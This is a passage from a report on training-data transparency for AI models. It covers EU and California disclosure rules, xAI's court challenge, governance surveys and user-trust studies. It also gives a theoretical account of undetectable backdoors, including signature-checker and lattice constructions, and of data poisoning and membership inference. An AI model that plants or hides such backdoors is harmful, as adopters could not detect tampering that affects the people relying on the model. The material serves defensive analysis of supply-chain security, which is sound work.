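The list of missing summaries includes GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. More surprisingly, it includes four IBM models and two from Writer. These two companies have the highest scores in the Stanford index, but the lab has found no summary from either. One possible reason is that both companies, which disclosed a lot in 2025 when researchers sent them questions, have not put the same effort into the European form. Another is that the summaries exist somewhere obscure. The lab says summaries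 are very hard to find, and it came across some of Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's almost by accident.

The defects the lab reported in August make it harder to trace a component. Most companies say they used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but don't give the version. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) put the archive at more than 9.5 petabytes, with pages going back to 2008, so readers can infer very little from its name about which pages a model learned from. The template requires companies to list the most important domains they crawled, but none had listed any. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and Anthropic's summary did not show whether Reddit was a source.

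Other entries are too vague to rely on. In its summary, Anthropic writes that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft writes in its own that it "may use" a certain method to filter out illegal content. Google published one document for a family of models, even though it trained them differently.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.) One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. It is not yet clear how much detail the Office will require from developers that publish a summary with little detail.

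### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 that the public in California can use, including free ones. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its own website. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics the summary must address. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether it cleaned or modified the data and why, when the data was collected and first used, and whether synthetic data was used.

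The law doesn't define "high-level", and developers have interpreted it loosely. OpenAI's statement covers its systems as a group. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the statement names broad kinds of source, such as public material and data from partners, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. AB 2013 contains no penalties, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

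xAI, the developer of Grok (since renamed SpaceXAI), sued California at the end of December 2025. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case went on, finding that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. xAI appealed. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, though one of them also pressed California's lawyer on where the state's power to demand information would end. As of 28 November the court had not published a decision. The law remains in force in the meantime, and the appeal concerns only whether to suspend it, so a ruling will not finally settle whether it is constitutional.

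### The developers' case for secrecy

xAI's central claim is that its datasets are trade secrets. In the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company calls them "valuable precisely because they are not public". If the state forces a company to publish such a secret, the argument goes, it takes the company's property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. xAI adds that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

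The trade secret argument has some merit. Developers put a lot of money and judgement into choosing data, and a competitor that learned of an unusually good source could obtain it too. Judge Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he called xAI's pleadings "generalized" and "abstract" because the company had not shown how its datasets differ from those of its competitors.

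OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted disclosures, which also weakens xAI's case. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that if California accepts disclosures as general as theirs, it becomes hard to argue that complying gives away anything valuable. But requiring less detail, while making the law easier to defend, also means people learn less from the summaries. If California instead demands enough detail to identify individual datasets, xAI's objection gets stronger.

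xAI's other main argument is that the law forces it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. California answers that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which states have more freedom to require, and Judge Bernal agreed that they probably count as commercial speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state on this point, on the grounds that people need such information to make choices as consumers and citizens. A win for xAI could reach well beyond training data, since many other laws on AI, and on health and the environment, also require companies to publish facts.

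Developers also have reason to keep their sources private because a list of them is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, and Wan and colleagues think that such lawsuits discourage disclosure across the industry. The risk of lawsuits is a quite convincing explanation of why the summaries are so vague, but a weak justification, at least in Europe, where one of the stated purposes of the disclosure duty is to help rightsholders enforce their rights.

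Google cited the risk of data poisoning to the Stanford team as a reason for withholding information about its training data. An attacker who knows which sites and datasets a developer uses knows where to plant harmful examples. This is a serious concern for small or unusual sources, especially ones the developer returns to regularly. It is a much less persuasive reason for secrecy about Common Crawl, which attackers already know about. Secrecy also harms security, because if someone does poison a source, the developer's customers cannot find out that they are affected.

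*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares the summaries required by California's AB 2013 to the list of ingredients on food. It notes that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind one of the first popular image generators, and that the public knows this only because outsiders could inspect the dataset. This is a good argument for letting outsiders inspect data, but a weaker one for AB 2013, because a high-level summary would presumably have described the dataset as images from the web, without revealing the abuse material.

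Orr (2026) objects from the opposite direction in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, arguing that even a detailed list of contents would miss what matters. Datasets result from a long series of improvised decisions, such as which pages a crawler visits first and what counts as good enough to keep. Documentation written afterwards turns these decisions into a tidy story and leaves out the reasons, so the people affected can't see that anyone made a decision, let alone contest it.

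Orr is concerned with accountability in general, but the point partly applies to security. Whether a poisoned page ended up in a model depends on the crawler's schedule and the developer's filters, and a list of domains reveals neither. But someone investigating a known case of tampering needs the list before the developer's reasons for choosing its data. Knowing why a developer values public invoice data, for example, is of little help without knowing whether it used the tampered set.

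### Whether a security team could use a summary

Take the insurer from earlier, whose security team knows that someone tampered with a public dataset of repair invoices and wants to know whether its base model learned from them. Suppose that the developer has filled in the European template properly, which few large developers have done. What the team could find out depends on how the data got in:

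| Route into the model | What a properly completed summary would show |
|---|---|
| A large public dataset | Its name |
| A small public dataset | Perhaps only a general description |
| A dataset bought from a broker | Its name, if it is publicly known |
| A website | Its domain, if it is in the top 10% by amount of content |
| Text generated by another model | That model's name, if it is on the market |
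| An earlier model that the developer modified | That model's name, but not its data |
| A retrieval store | Nothing |

A dataset of repair invoices would be a tiny part of a base model's training data, so it would most likely fall into the second row. If the summary named the dataset, the team would have a reason to worry but would still need to know which version the developer had used. The team could conclude almost nothing from its absence, as with an incomplete SBOM, because these summaries are incomplete by design. Even a developer with a perfect score in the Stanford index might not mention the invoices, because the index's indicators on sources cover only the five largest.

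Collection dates might help more than the names of data sources. If the developer finished collecting data before the tampering began, the model cannot have learned from the altered records, whatever its sources were. California requires developers to disclose the collection period for their datasets, and the EU requires it for crawled pages. The end date can rule out later tampering only if it is firm and applies to one particular model. It is not enough to say that "some data" runs up to a certain date, or to give one statement for all of a company's systems since 2018.

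The team needs an answer to one question about one dataset. The Commission recommends a similar arrangement for copyright, in which a rightsholder can ask whether a developer scraped a domain that its summary does not list, and the developer can choose whether to answer. Doing the same for compromised data would avoid most of the objections to publishing a full list. Rivals would learn little from one answer, and an attacker would learn little about where to strike next, since the tampering would already be public. But neither the European summary nor AB 2013 requires a developer to answer, and the insurer would have to trust that the answer was true.

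## Surveys, interviews and user studies: what people know and what makes them trust data

Developers may know more about their components than they publish, and adopters may know more than they could learn from a public page. Regulators, researchers and software companies have asked them directly, and a few researchers have also run experiments on what people do with information about training data.

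### Whether organisations know which models they run

An organisation can't look up the components of a model that it doesn't know it has. Harness, a company that sells tools for building and securing software, surveyed 500 security practitioners in the US, the UK, France and Germany. According to VentureBeat, 62% had no way to tell where large language models were in use across their organisation. VentureBeat doesn't give the wording of the question or explain how Harness found its respondents, and both could affect the result a lot. For example, someone who can list every official model, but not every chatbot colleagues use in a browser, might count as not knowing. Harness also stands to gain if security teams believe they have this problem. The survey is fair evidence that many security staff feel poorly informed, but only weak evidence that the true figure is near 62%.

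A survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries produced an even higher number. FT Longitude ran it with Microsoft and SAS, which sells risk and compliance software. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 92% said at least one language model at their bank had been developed or was operating outside formal governance. A bank with many models needs only one outside governance to be counted, so the figure is less surprising than it looks. Respondents must also have known about the models they reported, so the figure shows that models often bypass the official process, not that nobody knows about them.

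Surveys of this kind miss models respondents have never heard of. They can also exaggerate an organization's ignorance, because a security officer may know nothing about a model the data science team has documented thoroughly. They are best at measuring what respondents believe and do, such as whether they keep a list of models or ask suppliers about training data. They cannot show whether the list is complete or the supplier's answer was true.

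UK financial firms gave their regulators more reassuring answers than the banking leaders gave. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a survey of 196 firms in October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, and 84% had a central forum for AI governance or model risk. Among the banking leaders, only 18% said their governance processes were fully operational and embedded, and 26% had no dedicated policy on AI model risk.

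Both sets of answers could be honest, because having a policy is easier than applying it to every model. But firms have a reason to look orderly when they answer their regulator, and a company that sells governance software may benefit from asking questions that expose gaps.

The FCA has also published observations from its own supervision, which depend less on how firms describe themselves. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance. Others had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation. The FCA attributes these failings only to "some firms", so its observations show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

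Counting systems is hard too. One member of the AI Consortium, a forum that the Bank and the FCA run, noted that firms define an AI use case inconsistently (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Two firms with identical software could therefore report different numbers of use cases.

### What firms know about the systems they buy

In the same UK survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems that they had developed themselves. Only 24% did for third-party systems, and most relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 81% relied on assurances and contracts for third-party systems that they rated as highly material, meaning that the systems have a large impact on the business. Third parties supplied 53% of all highly material systems, compared with 39% of all the AI systems that firms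 reported.

These detailed results describe only the 105 firms that completed the full survey, not the whole sector. Ten respondents accounted for 62% of the highly material systems, so the 53% figure mostly describes what a few large firms buy. The question was also about what firms rely on, so a firm that had extensive documentation from a vendor but never studied it could still truthfully answer that it relied on the vendor's assurances.

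The 77% probably overstates how much firms know about their own systems' components, because an "internally developed" system can still contain someone else's base model. The insurer's claims assistant would very likely count as internal, but its engineers could understand their own work on it deeply and still not know whether the base model was trained on the tampered invoices.

An earlier round of the survey, in 2024, asked 118 firms how well they understood the AI they used (Finextra, *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*). Partial understanding was reported by 46% and complete understanding by 34%, and Lewis Silkin (2024) attributes the gaps largely to third-party models. The questions and respondents have since changed, so the two rounds can't be used to show a trend. The 34% also shows why self-reports need care. A firm that uses only simple statistical models might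 understand them completely, but a firm that uses a large language model does not, because even the developers can't fully explain what such models do.

In the banking survey, 63% were willing to use a model that gave little or no insight into its decisions if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than one they could explain. This suggests that many buyers would accept knowing less in exchange for a better product, although they might answer differently about where the data came from. Lewis Silkin, however, lists transparency about training data among the terms that UK firms increasingly focus on when they negotiate AI contracts.

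### What practitioners say about datasets and pretrained models

Interviewers have talked to far fewer people but have asked more about data. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes a study of 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, which identified documentation as one of the biggest challenges in building and deploying machine learning. The documentation of public datasets was "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data". The study took place before most companies used large language models, but the audits of Hugging Face suggest that the complaint would still be fair.

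*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how a working group extended the SPDX format to AI, and reports ten more interviews. Between 2022 and mid-2023, the researchers emailed people in their professional networks who had worked with SBOMs or developed AI software, and selected ten of those who replied. They asked participants 18 questions about their past projects, what traceability meant to them, which tools they used and what they would want from an AIBOM. The researchers did not show participants the fields they had drafted, so participants had to come up with their own.

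The participants described current traceability as ad hoc and inadequate. An executive at a healthcare software company called it "a general mystery across the industry". The executive had 25 years of experience in software and four with SBOMs, but none in developing AI, so the remark is better evidence of how the field looks to a buyer than of what developers know.

A lead data scientist listed what a user of a pretrained model wants to know: the licence, the support available, which training data the developer used and when, which demographic groups it covered, what biases the model has, how accurate it is and how the developer tested it. These are sensible questions about whether the model is legal to use and suited to the job, but the list doesn't cover who could have altered the data or the model file. An adopter who relied on it might therefore accept a poisoned model that had good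 documentation.

The study had only ten participants, chosen from the researchers' own contacts, so it can describe a problem but can't show how common it is. The researchers were also developing a standard meant to solve the problem, and people who work with SBOMs are probably more bothered by missing records than most people are.

### Why records go missing

One reason records go unwritten is that writing them brings little reward. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), a review of documentation practice, reports that practitioners accept that the benefits of documentation could outweigh its costs, but are less likely to prioritise it when their organisation gives them no clear incentive. A machine-learning engineer at a start-up told the AIBOM researchers that start-ups usually put documentation off, and that the engineer later spent a great deal of time explaining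 things that could have been written down. In that case, the company that put off the work also lost the time. When a model passes through several owners, the person who most needs the record may be someone the first developer doesn't know, who fine-tunes the model years later, and the first developer gains nothing from helping.

*Unpacking AI's black box*, which draws on Grác and Ukrop's work at the software company Red Hat, reports that facts such as the hardware, library versions and amount of computation are often available only during training. The 2024 review found that when practitioners don't write things down during development, reconstructing them later can be slow and prone to error. VentureBeat describes organisations with older models whose original training code no longer exists. It also notes that adapters can change a model's weights without version control, which makes it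 hard to tell which version is running.

Even a diligent organisation may be unable to write the full record of an AI system by itself. Grác and Ukrop point out that one organisation may train a base model while another holds all the details of its fine-tuning. Facts about how the system is used may emerge only when it goes into production, so someone has to collect the parts of the record. Grác and Ukrop add that most users who received an AIBOM could not check that it matched the model.

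Suppliers may also doubt that anyone wants the records. In 2022 the Linux Foundation surveyed 412 organisations about SBOMs. According to *SBOM Challenges for Developers* (2025), 76% were working on adopting them, but there were concerns that the industry had not agreed on what an SBOM should contain and that its value to customers was unclear. In 2023 Xia and colleagues interviewed people about SBOMs and identified needs including incentives to produce them, ways to share only part of their content, and ways to check that the content was true. Progress since then seems slow. In June 2025, 48% of security professionals surveyed by Lineaje, another security vendor, said their organisations were falling behind on SBOM requirements. These findings concern ordinary software, where tools can generate much of an SBOM automatically. Recording a dataset's history depends more on people writing down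 what they did.

Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these reasons contributes. Interviews are poorly suited to measuring this, because people may be more willing to say they were too busy than to say their employer had something to hide.

### Whether people notice a fault in the data

An adopter who can see the training data still has to recognise what is wrong with it. Chen, Jang and Sundar tested whether people can do this in three experiments with 769 participants (*Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, 2025). They built 12 versions of a prototype system for reading emotions from faces and showed participants images from its training data. In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black, so a system could learn to use race as a sign of emotion. In the second, some participants saw only white faces, both happy and sad. The third combined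 these arrangements with their opposites, such as happy Black and sad white faces, and added a version in which race and emotion were unrelated. The researchers then asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally.

Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that most participants noticed no bias in any of the three experiments. Black participants were more likely to notice it in the third experiment, often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Participants judged the system by its performance, calling it biased when they saw it misread Black faces but read white faces well, and paid little attention to the training data.

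The participants were members of the public, and a data engineer would probably have counted the faces in each group. Some participants may have noticed the pattern without realising that a system would learn from it, since the question was about how the system treated people. But the pattern was about as visible as a fault in training data can be, and a few hundred altered invoices among a million would be far harder to spot by eye. Judging a system by its performance worked quite well here, but backdoors exploit that habit by leaving performance normal until they are triggered.

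### More trust and better-placed trust

Most people will never inspect training data themselves, so researchers have looked for ways to describe it to them. One approach is the data-centric explanation, which tells users how the developer collected the data, which groups of people it covers, its recommended uses and what problems it may have. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) covers this approach in a review of user studies, some of which found that information about training data helps people understand a model.

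Understanding is useful, but to improve security, documentation also needs to raise people's trust in good data and lower their trust in bad data. If it makes them trust every system more, they become easier to fool. Researchers can tell these effects apart only if they vary the quality of the data being documented.

*Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (Chen and Sundar, 2023) reports an experiment with 430 participants and a prototype classification system. Participants saw training images with either high-quality or low-quality labels. The researchers also varied who had done the labelling (other people or the participants themselves) and whether the system then performed fairly, performed with a racial bias, or gave no results. High-quality labels made the training data seem more credible, which increased trust in the system. They no longer had this effect on trust when the system showed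 bias.

That is mostly encouraging, since trust should fall when a system visibly misbehaves. However, Penn State reports that some aspects of trust fell while others stayed high. The experiment also compared good labels with bad ones rather than with no information, so we can't tell from it whether seeing labels at all was reassuring.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) provides evidence that visible safeguards reassure people. The researchers recruited 62 machine-learning practitioners through social media and direct contact, without telling them the study was about security. Participants rated how comfortable they would be running four short programs that load a shared model. Two of the programs were identical except that a setting called "safe mode" was on in one and off in the other. The ratings differed by more than chance would explain, and the researchers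 concluded that visible security features meaningfully influence how safe loading a model feels.

Some of that comfort may be deserved, because a safety setting can block real attacks. But the ratings measure how safe people felt, and people can feel safer than they are. Knowing that Hugging Face scans the models on its site for malicious code may reassure practitioners, for example, but in early 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found malicious models there that the scanner had missed.

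The clearest test of better-placed trust is the simulated market for AI systems in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026). Participants worked through three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews, over ten rounds. In each round they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, which represented how well it would handle new cases. The researchers varied the share of poor systems (low, medium or high) and whether participants saw no scores or only the accuracy score. Another group saw both scores in the market with the most poor systems.

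Without scores, people used AI too little when few systems were poor and too much when many were. With the accuracy score, they avoided most of the poor systems. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, though it was smaller where poor systems dominated. The score did not change how often people delegated. It led them to choose better systems without making them more trusting overall, as good documentation should.

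The group that saw both scores also avoided the poor systems, but became too cautious. They delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and did about 20% worse than if they had delegated everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that aversion to risk may be one reason. Some excess caution might be worthwhile in a security setting, but the result is evidence that telling people more does not always help them choose well. Only this group saw the data-quality score, so it is hard to say how much that score would help in a market with fewer poor systems.

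Participants in this market saw accurate scores, each a single number, an advantage that adopters of real models lack. A model card can run to several pages, and the company that wants people to use the model usually writes it. Erlei and colleagues compare disclosure in other markets, where displaying hygiene grades more prominently improved restaurants' practices and moved customers towards cleaner restaurants. Inspectors assign those grades, but if restaurants could grade themselves, customers who had learned to rely on the grades might be worse off than those who ignored them.

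## Theory: what a finished model can and cannot reveal

If adopters could find every weakness by examining a finished model, they would have much less need for records of how it was made. Several theoretical results show limits on what such an examination can achieve. Most apply under narrower conditions than their main claims suggest, and some depend on who the attacker is.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

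*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits of the requested amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

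The bank expected a model trained by an ordinary procedure, Train. The company instead ran Backdoor, which produces a model and a key. A third procedure, Activate, uses the key to turn any input into a very similar one that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish models made by Backdoor from models made by Train noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the model's size n, such as n² or n³, as opposed to 2ⁿ.

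The strength of this guarantee depends on what the tester can see. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, while a white-box tester also has the weights, the architecture and the training data.

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The company adds a signature checker that treats one part of each input to the model as a message and another part as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check, and the model answers them normally. If an input passes, the checker changes the answer. To find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, the bank would have to forge a signature.

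This construction works for any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. Most cryptographers believe they do, though nobody has proved it. But the construction isn't designed to hide the checker from someone who reads the weights. That person might notice the extra machinery, even if they couldn't find an input that triggers it.

Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to modify any neural network, by adding one layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent (the standard training method) leaves it unchanged. Anyone who tried to fine-tune such a network would presumably notice that the training had no effect.

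The white-box results are stronger, but they cover only very simple networks. One applies to random Fourier features, a method that fixes the first layer's weights at random values and trains only the output layer. The company runs exactly the agreed method on the agreed data, but draws the random values from a distribution with a hidden periodic pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can add a fixed vector to any input and flip the sign of every feature, which flips the answer. Distinguishing these values from truly random ones is as hard as finding short vectors in lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of unit. It relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

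In both white-box constructions, the training data is clean. A perfect AIBOM would list the right datasets with the right hashes, and the model would still have a backdoor. To rule out a backdoor, the bank would also need to know where the random numbers came from, for example by supplying them itself and requiring a proof that the company used them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this, but point out that it only suits a customer who is buying computing power, because one who is paying for expertise has no agreed training procedure to check against.

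Later papers extend the white-box results to deeper networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) adapts the method to modern transformer and convolutional networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that for some deep networks, even unlimited computing power would not help a tester detect the backdoor. The proof requires that the first layer be a random matrix that compresses the input and stays fixed during training, that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers in a limited range. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, clean and tampered models differ statistically by roughly √(m/n). For a million numbers compressed into a hundred, that is about 1%, ignoring smaller factors.

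This backdoor lets its owner change an input a great deal while barely changing the model's output. Untampered models of this kind also have pairs of very different inputs that produce nearly the same output, so finding a pair would not prove tampering. The trainer plants the backdoor by choosing the random matrix so that they know a pair in advance. To find one, anyone else would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

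| Construction | Models covered | What the tester sees | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker (2022) | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features (2022) | One hidden layer of cosine units | Everything | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU network (2022) | One hidden layer of ReLU units | Everything | Planted clique is hard |
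| Compressing first layer (2026) | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | Everything | None |

These proofs mostly don't cover language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction that does, but it is far too inefficient to use, and even its models without a backdoor must contain deliberately scrambled circuits. They also report that in the 2022 lattice construction, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model more effectively than those made with the key, so the undetectable backdoor gives its owner no special power.

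These theorems cover the worst case, in which the attacker trained the model, knows cryptography and wants to stay hidden. They imply that an adopter who distrusts a model's trainer cannot establish that the model is safe by inspection alone, however good the inspection. They don't show that ordinary faults are hidden. A batch of mislabelled invoices, for example, isn't designed to look like random noise, so a test that fails against a cryptographer may well find it.

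### Poisoned data gives an attacker less power

In all the constructions above, the attacker trains the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who only contributes data is in a weaker position. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers and teaches it to the model through labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

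Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard.

The defender needs examples known to be triggers, which someone who doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have. The proof is also about working out the trigger rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. And it doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to the secret rather than only choosing their labels.

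Still, if the security advisory includes the altered records, the insurer with the tampered repair invoices has examples of the trigger and can at least try to reconstruct the rule. It would have no such examples if the small company that fine-tuned its model had planted a backdoor in the weights. In theory, then, not knowing who trained a model is more dangerous than not knowing all of its data.

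### Whether the assumptions survived 2026

In 2026, AI systems refuted one famous hardness assumption, with computer-checked proofs, and weakened the case for another. The 2022 proofs still appear to stand despite these results.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. In October, OpenAI published a refutation that it had verified in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its algorithm is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains, so it leaves open whether P equals NP. One-way functions only require that no polynomial-time algorithm can invert them, so the refutation does not rule them out. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* notes that the result does not directly break existing encryption.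 The refutation also doesn't affect planted clique, because people already knew how to solve it in slightly more than polynomial time.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking certain structured lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes encryption efficient. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's other three papers increased the company's confidence in unstructured lattices. The 2022 backdoor uses arbitrary lattices, so the attack does not apply to it. The attack is also impractical. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that it would matter only in a world with quantum computers at least as large as the Earth.

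Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services has proposed a fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely tied to general lattices. The claim is unconfirmed, and The Quantum Insider's *Amazon Researcher Claims Quantum Algorithm Could Challenge PQC Foundations* describes the work as early. If the algorithm is correct, the proof for random Fourier features loses its support, although a defender would probably still need a large quantum computer to find the backdoor.

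Individual signature schemes may also be broken. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced in early December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, after warnings from the US government. But an attacker who wanted to add a signature checker to a model could choose another scheme, because any one-way function is enough to build a signature scheme.

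### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains that one might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, just as people wash their hands without first checking them for germs.

The method builds on an old trick for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute 27 + 58, you pick a random number, say 40, and have the program compute 27 + 40 = 67 and 58 − 40 = 18, then 67 + 18 = 85. You repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common answer. Each input looks random, so a saboteur gains nothing by corrupting the answer to 27 + 58.

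A similar procedure can neutralise backdoors in a model, but only if the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. A malicious trainer cannot break this assumption, because it is about the world rather than the model. The procedure needs only the model's outputs, not its weights. Some simple scoring tasks might meet the condition, but there is no reason to think that reading a free-text insurance claim does. The 2024 paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for real models.

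The 2022 paper describes a more general defence, in which the adopter adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the model's answers. This works against backdoors that rely on changes to the input much smaller than the noise. But a trainer who knows how much noise the adopter will add can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and too much noise ruins the model's accuracy.

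### Whether a model can prove what it learned from

Suppose the insurer has no backdoor to look for and only wants to know whether its base model was trained on the tampered invoices. The developer won't help, so the insurer tries membership inference, guessing from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. Models usually have a lower loss on text they were trained on (roughly, they predict it better). The insurer measures the loss on the invoices and finds it is low.

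Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that such a result is not proof. A convincing test needs a known false-positive rate, which is the chance that it would flag a model that never trained on the data. To measure that rate, the insurer would have to train comparison models in the same way on the same data minus the invoices. It doesn't know what the rest of the data was, and couldn't afford to train the models even if it did.

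Researchers have tried several substitutes for the missing comparison:

- They compare the suspect text with text published after the model's training ended. But newer text mentions newer events and may differ in style, so the model could find it more surprising for that reason alone.
- They use only text from just before and just after the cut-off date. This removes most of the difference, but says nothing about older text. The developer may also have collected the source in question long before the official cut-off, in which case the test looks for text that was never there.
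- They compare a published text with unpublished drafts. But publication affects what other people write. A model that never trained on the *Harry Potter* books would still find "Harry Potter" more natural than "Leo Osborne", because so many other pages mention Harry Potter.

The last problem would affect the insurer too. Other datasets may include copies of the invoices, or invoices from the same repair shops, and the model could have learned from those.

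Zhang and colleagues allow three exceptions. In one, the publisher of a dataset adds a canary, a random string that carries no information, before releasing it. Anyone can later rank the canary against all the strings the publisher might have chosen, from the highest to the lowest probability the model assigns them. If the model was not trained on the canary, the chance that it ranks among the top k of N possible strings is at most k/N. For example, a random nine-digit number would rank in the top thousand by luck at most one time in a million. The test needs no comparison model because the publisher chose the canary at random, so the unchosen strings serve as the comparison.

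A publisher can also watermark text by slightly favouring a secret, randomly chosen set of words. A model trained on the text picks up the preference, and a statistical test can detect it even if only 5% of the training text had the watermark. The remaining exception is verbatim extraction, where a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long, unusual passage that it would be extremely unlikely to produce by chance.

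Canaries and watermarks only work if someone planned ahead. If the publisher of the repair invoices had put a different canary in each version, the insurer might be able to show that its base model was trained on the tampered version. A negative result would prove much less, since the developer's filters might have removed the canary and kept the invoices. Some trainers could also leave proof of their identity in a model. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the trainer of a suitable network can use the kind of backdoor they describe as a signature, which anyone can check by running the model on two inputs.

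The argument against membership inference is about proof to a third party, such as a judge. The insurer may not need evidence that strong. If a test gave even a moderate reason to suspect the base model, switching to another might be cheaper than waiting for certainty. The insurer also knows which phrase the attacker paired with approvals, so it can test directly whether the phrase changes the model's recommendations, regardless of where the model learned the association.

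### Why good records go unpaid for

Adopters who cannot judge a model by inspecting it also struggle to reward suppliers who document their models properly. George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* uses second-hand cars to explain how trade in good products can collapse when only the seller knows their quality. Trade in good models can collapse for the same reason.

Two hypothetical companies sell fine-tuned models to insurers. One screens its data and keeps accurate records. The other does neither, but its model card looks just as good.

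| | Documented model | Undocumented model |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to a buyer | $150,000 | $90,000 |
| Cost to make | $130,000 | $80,000 |

A buyer who can't tell documented models from undocumented ones will pay at most the average value, $120,000. The careful company loses $10,000 on every sale at that price, so it either leaves the market or stops keeping records. Buyers realise that only undocumented models are left and pay $90,000, which still gives the careless company a profit of $10,000. Nobody sells a documented model, even though buyers would have paid $150,000 for one, which is more than it costs to make.

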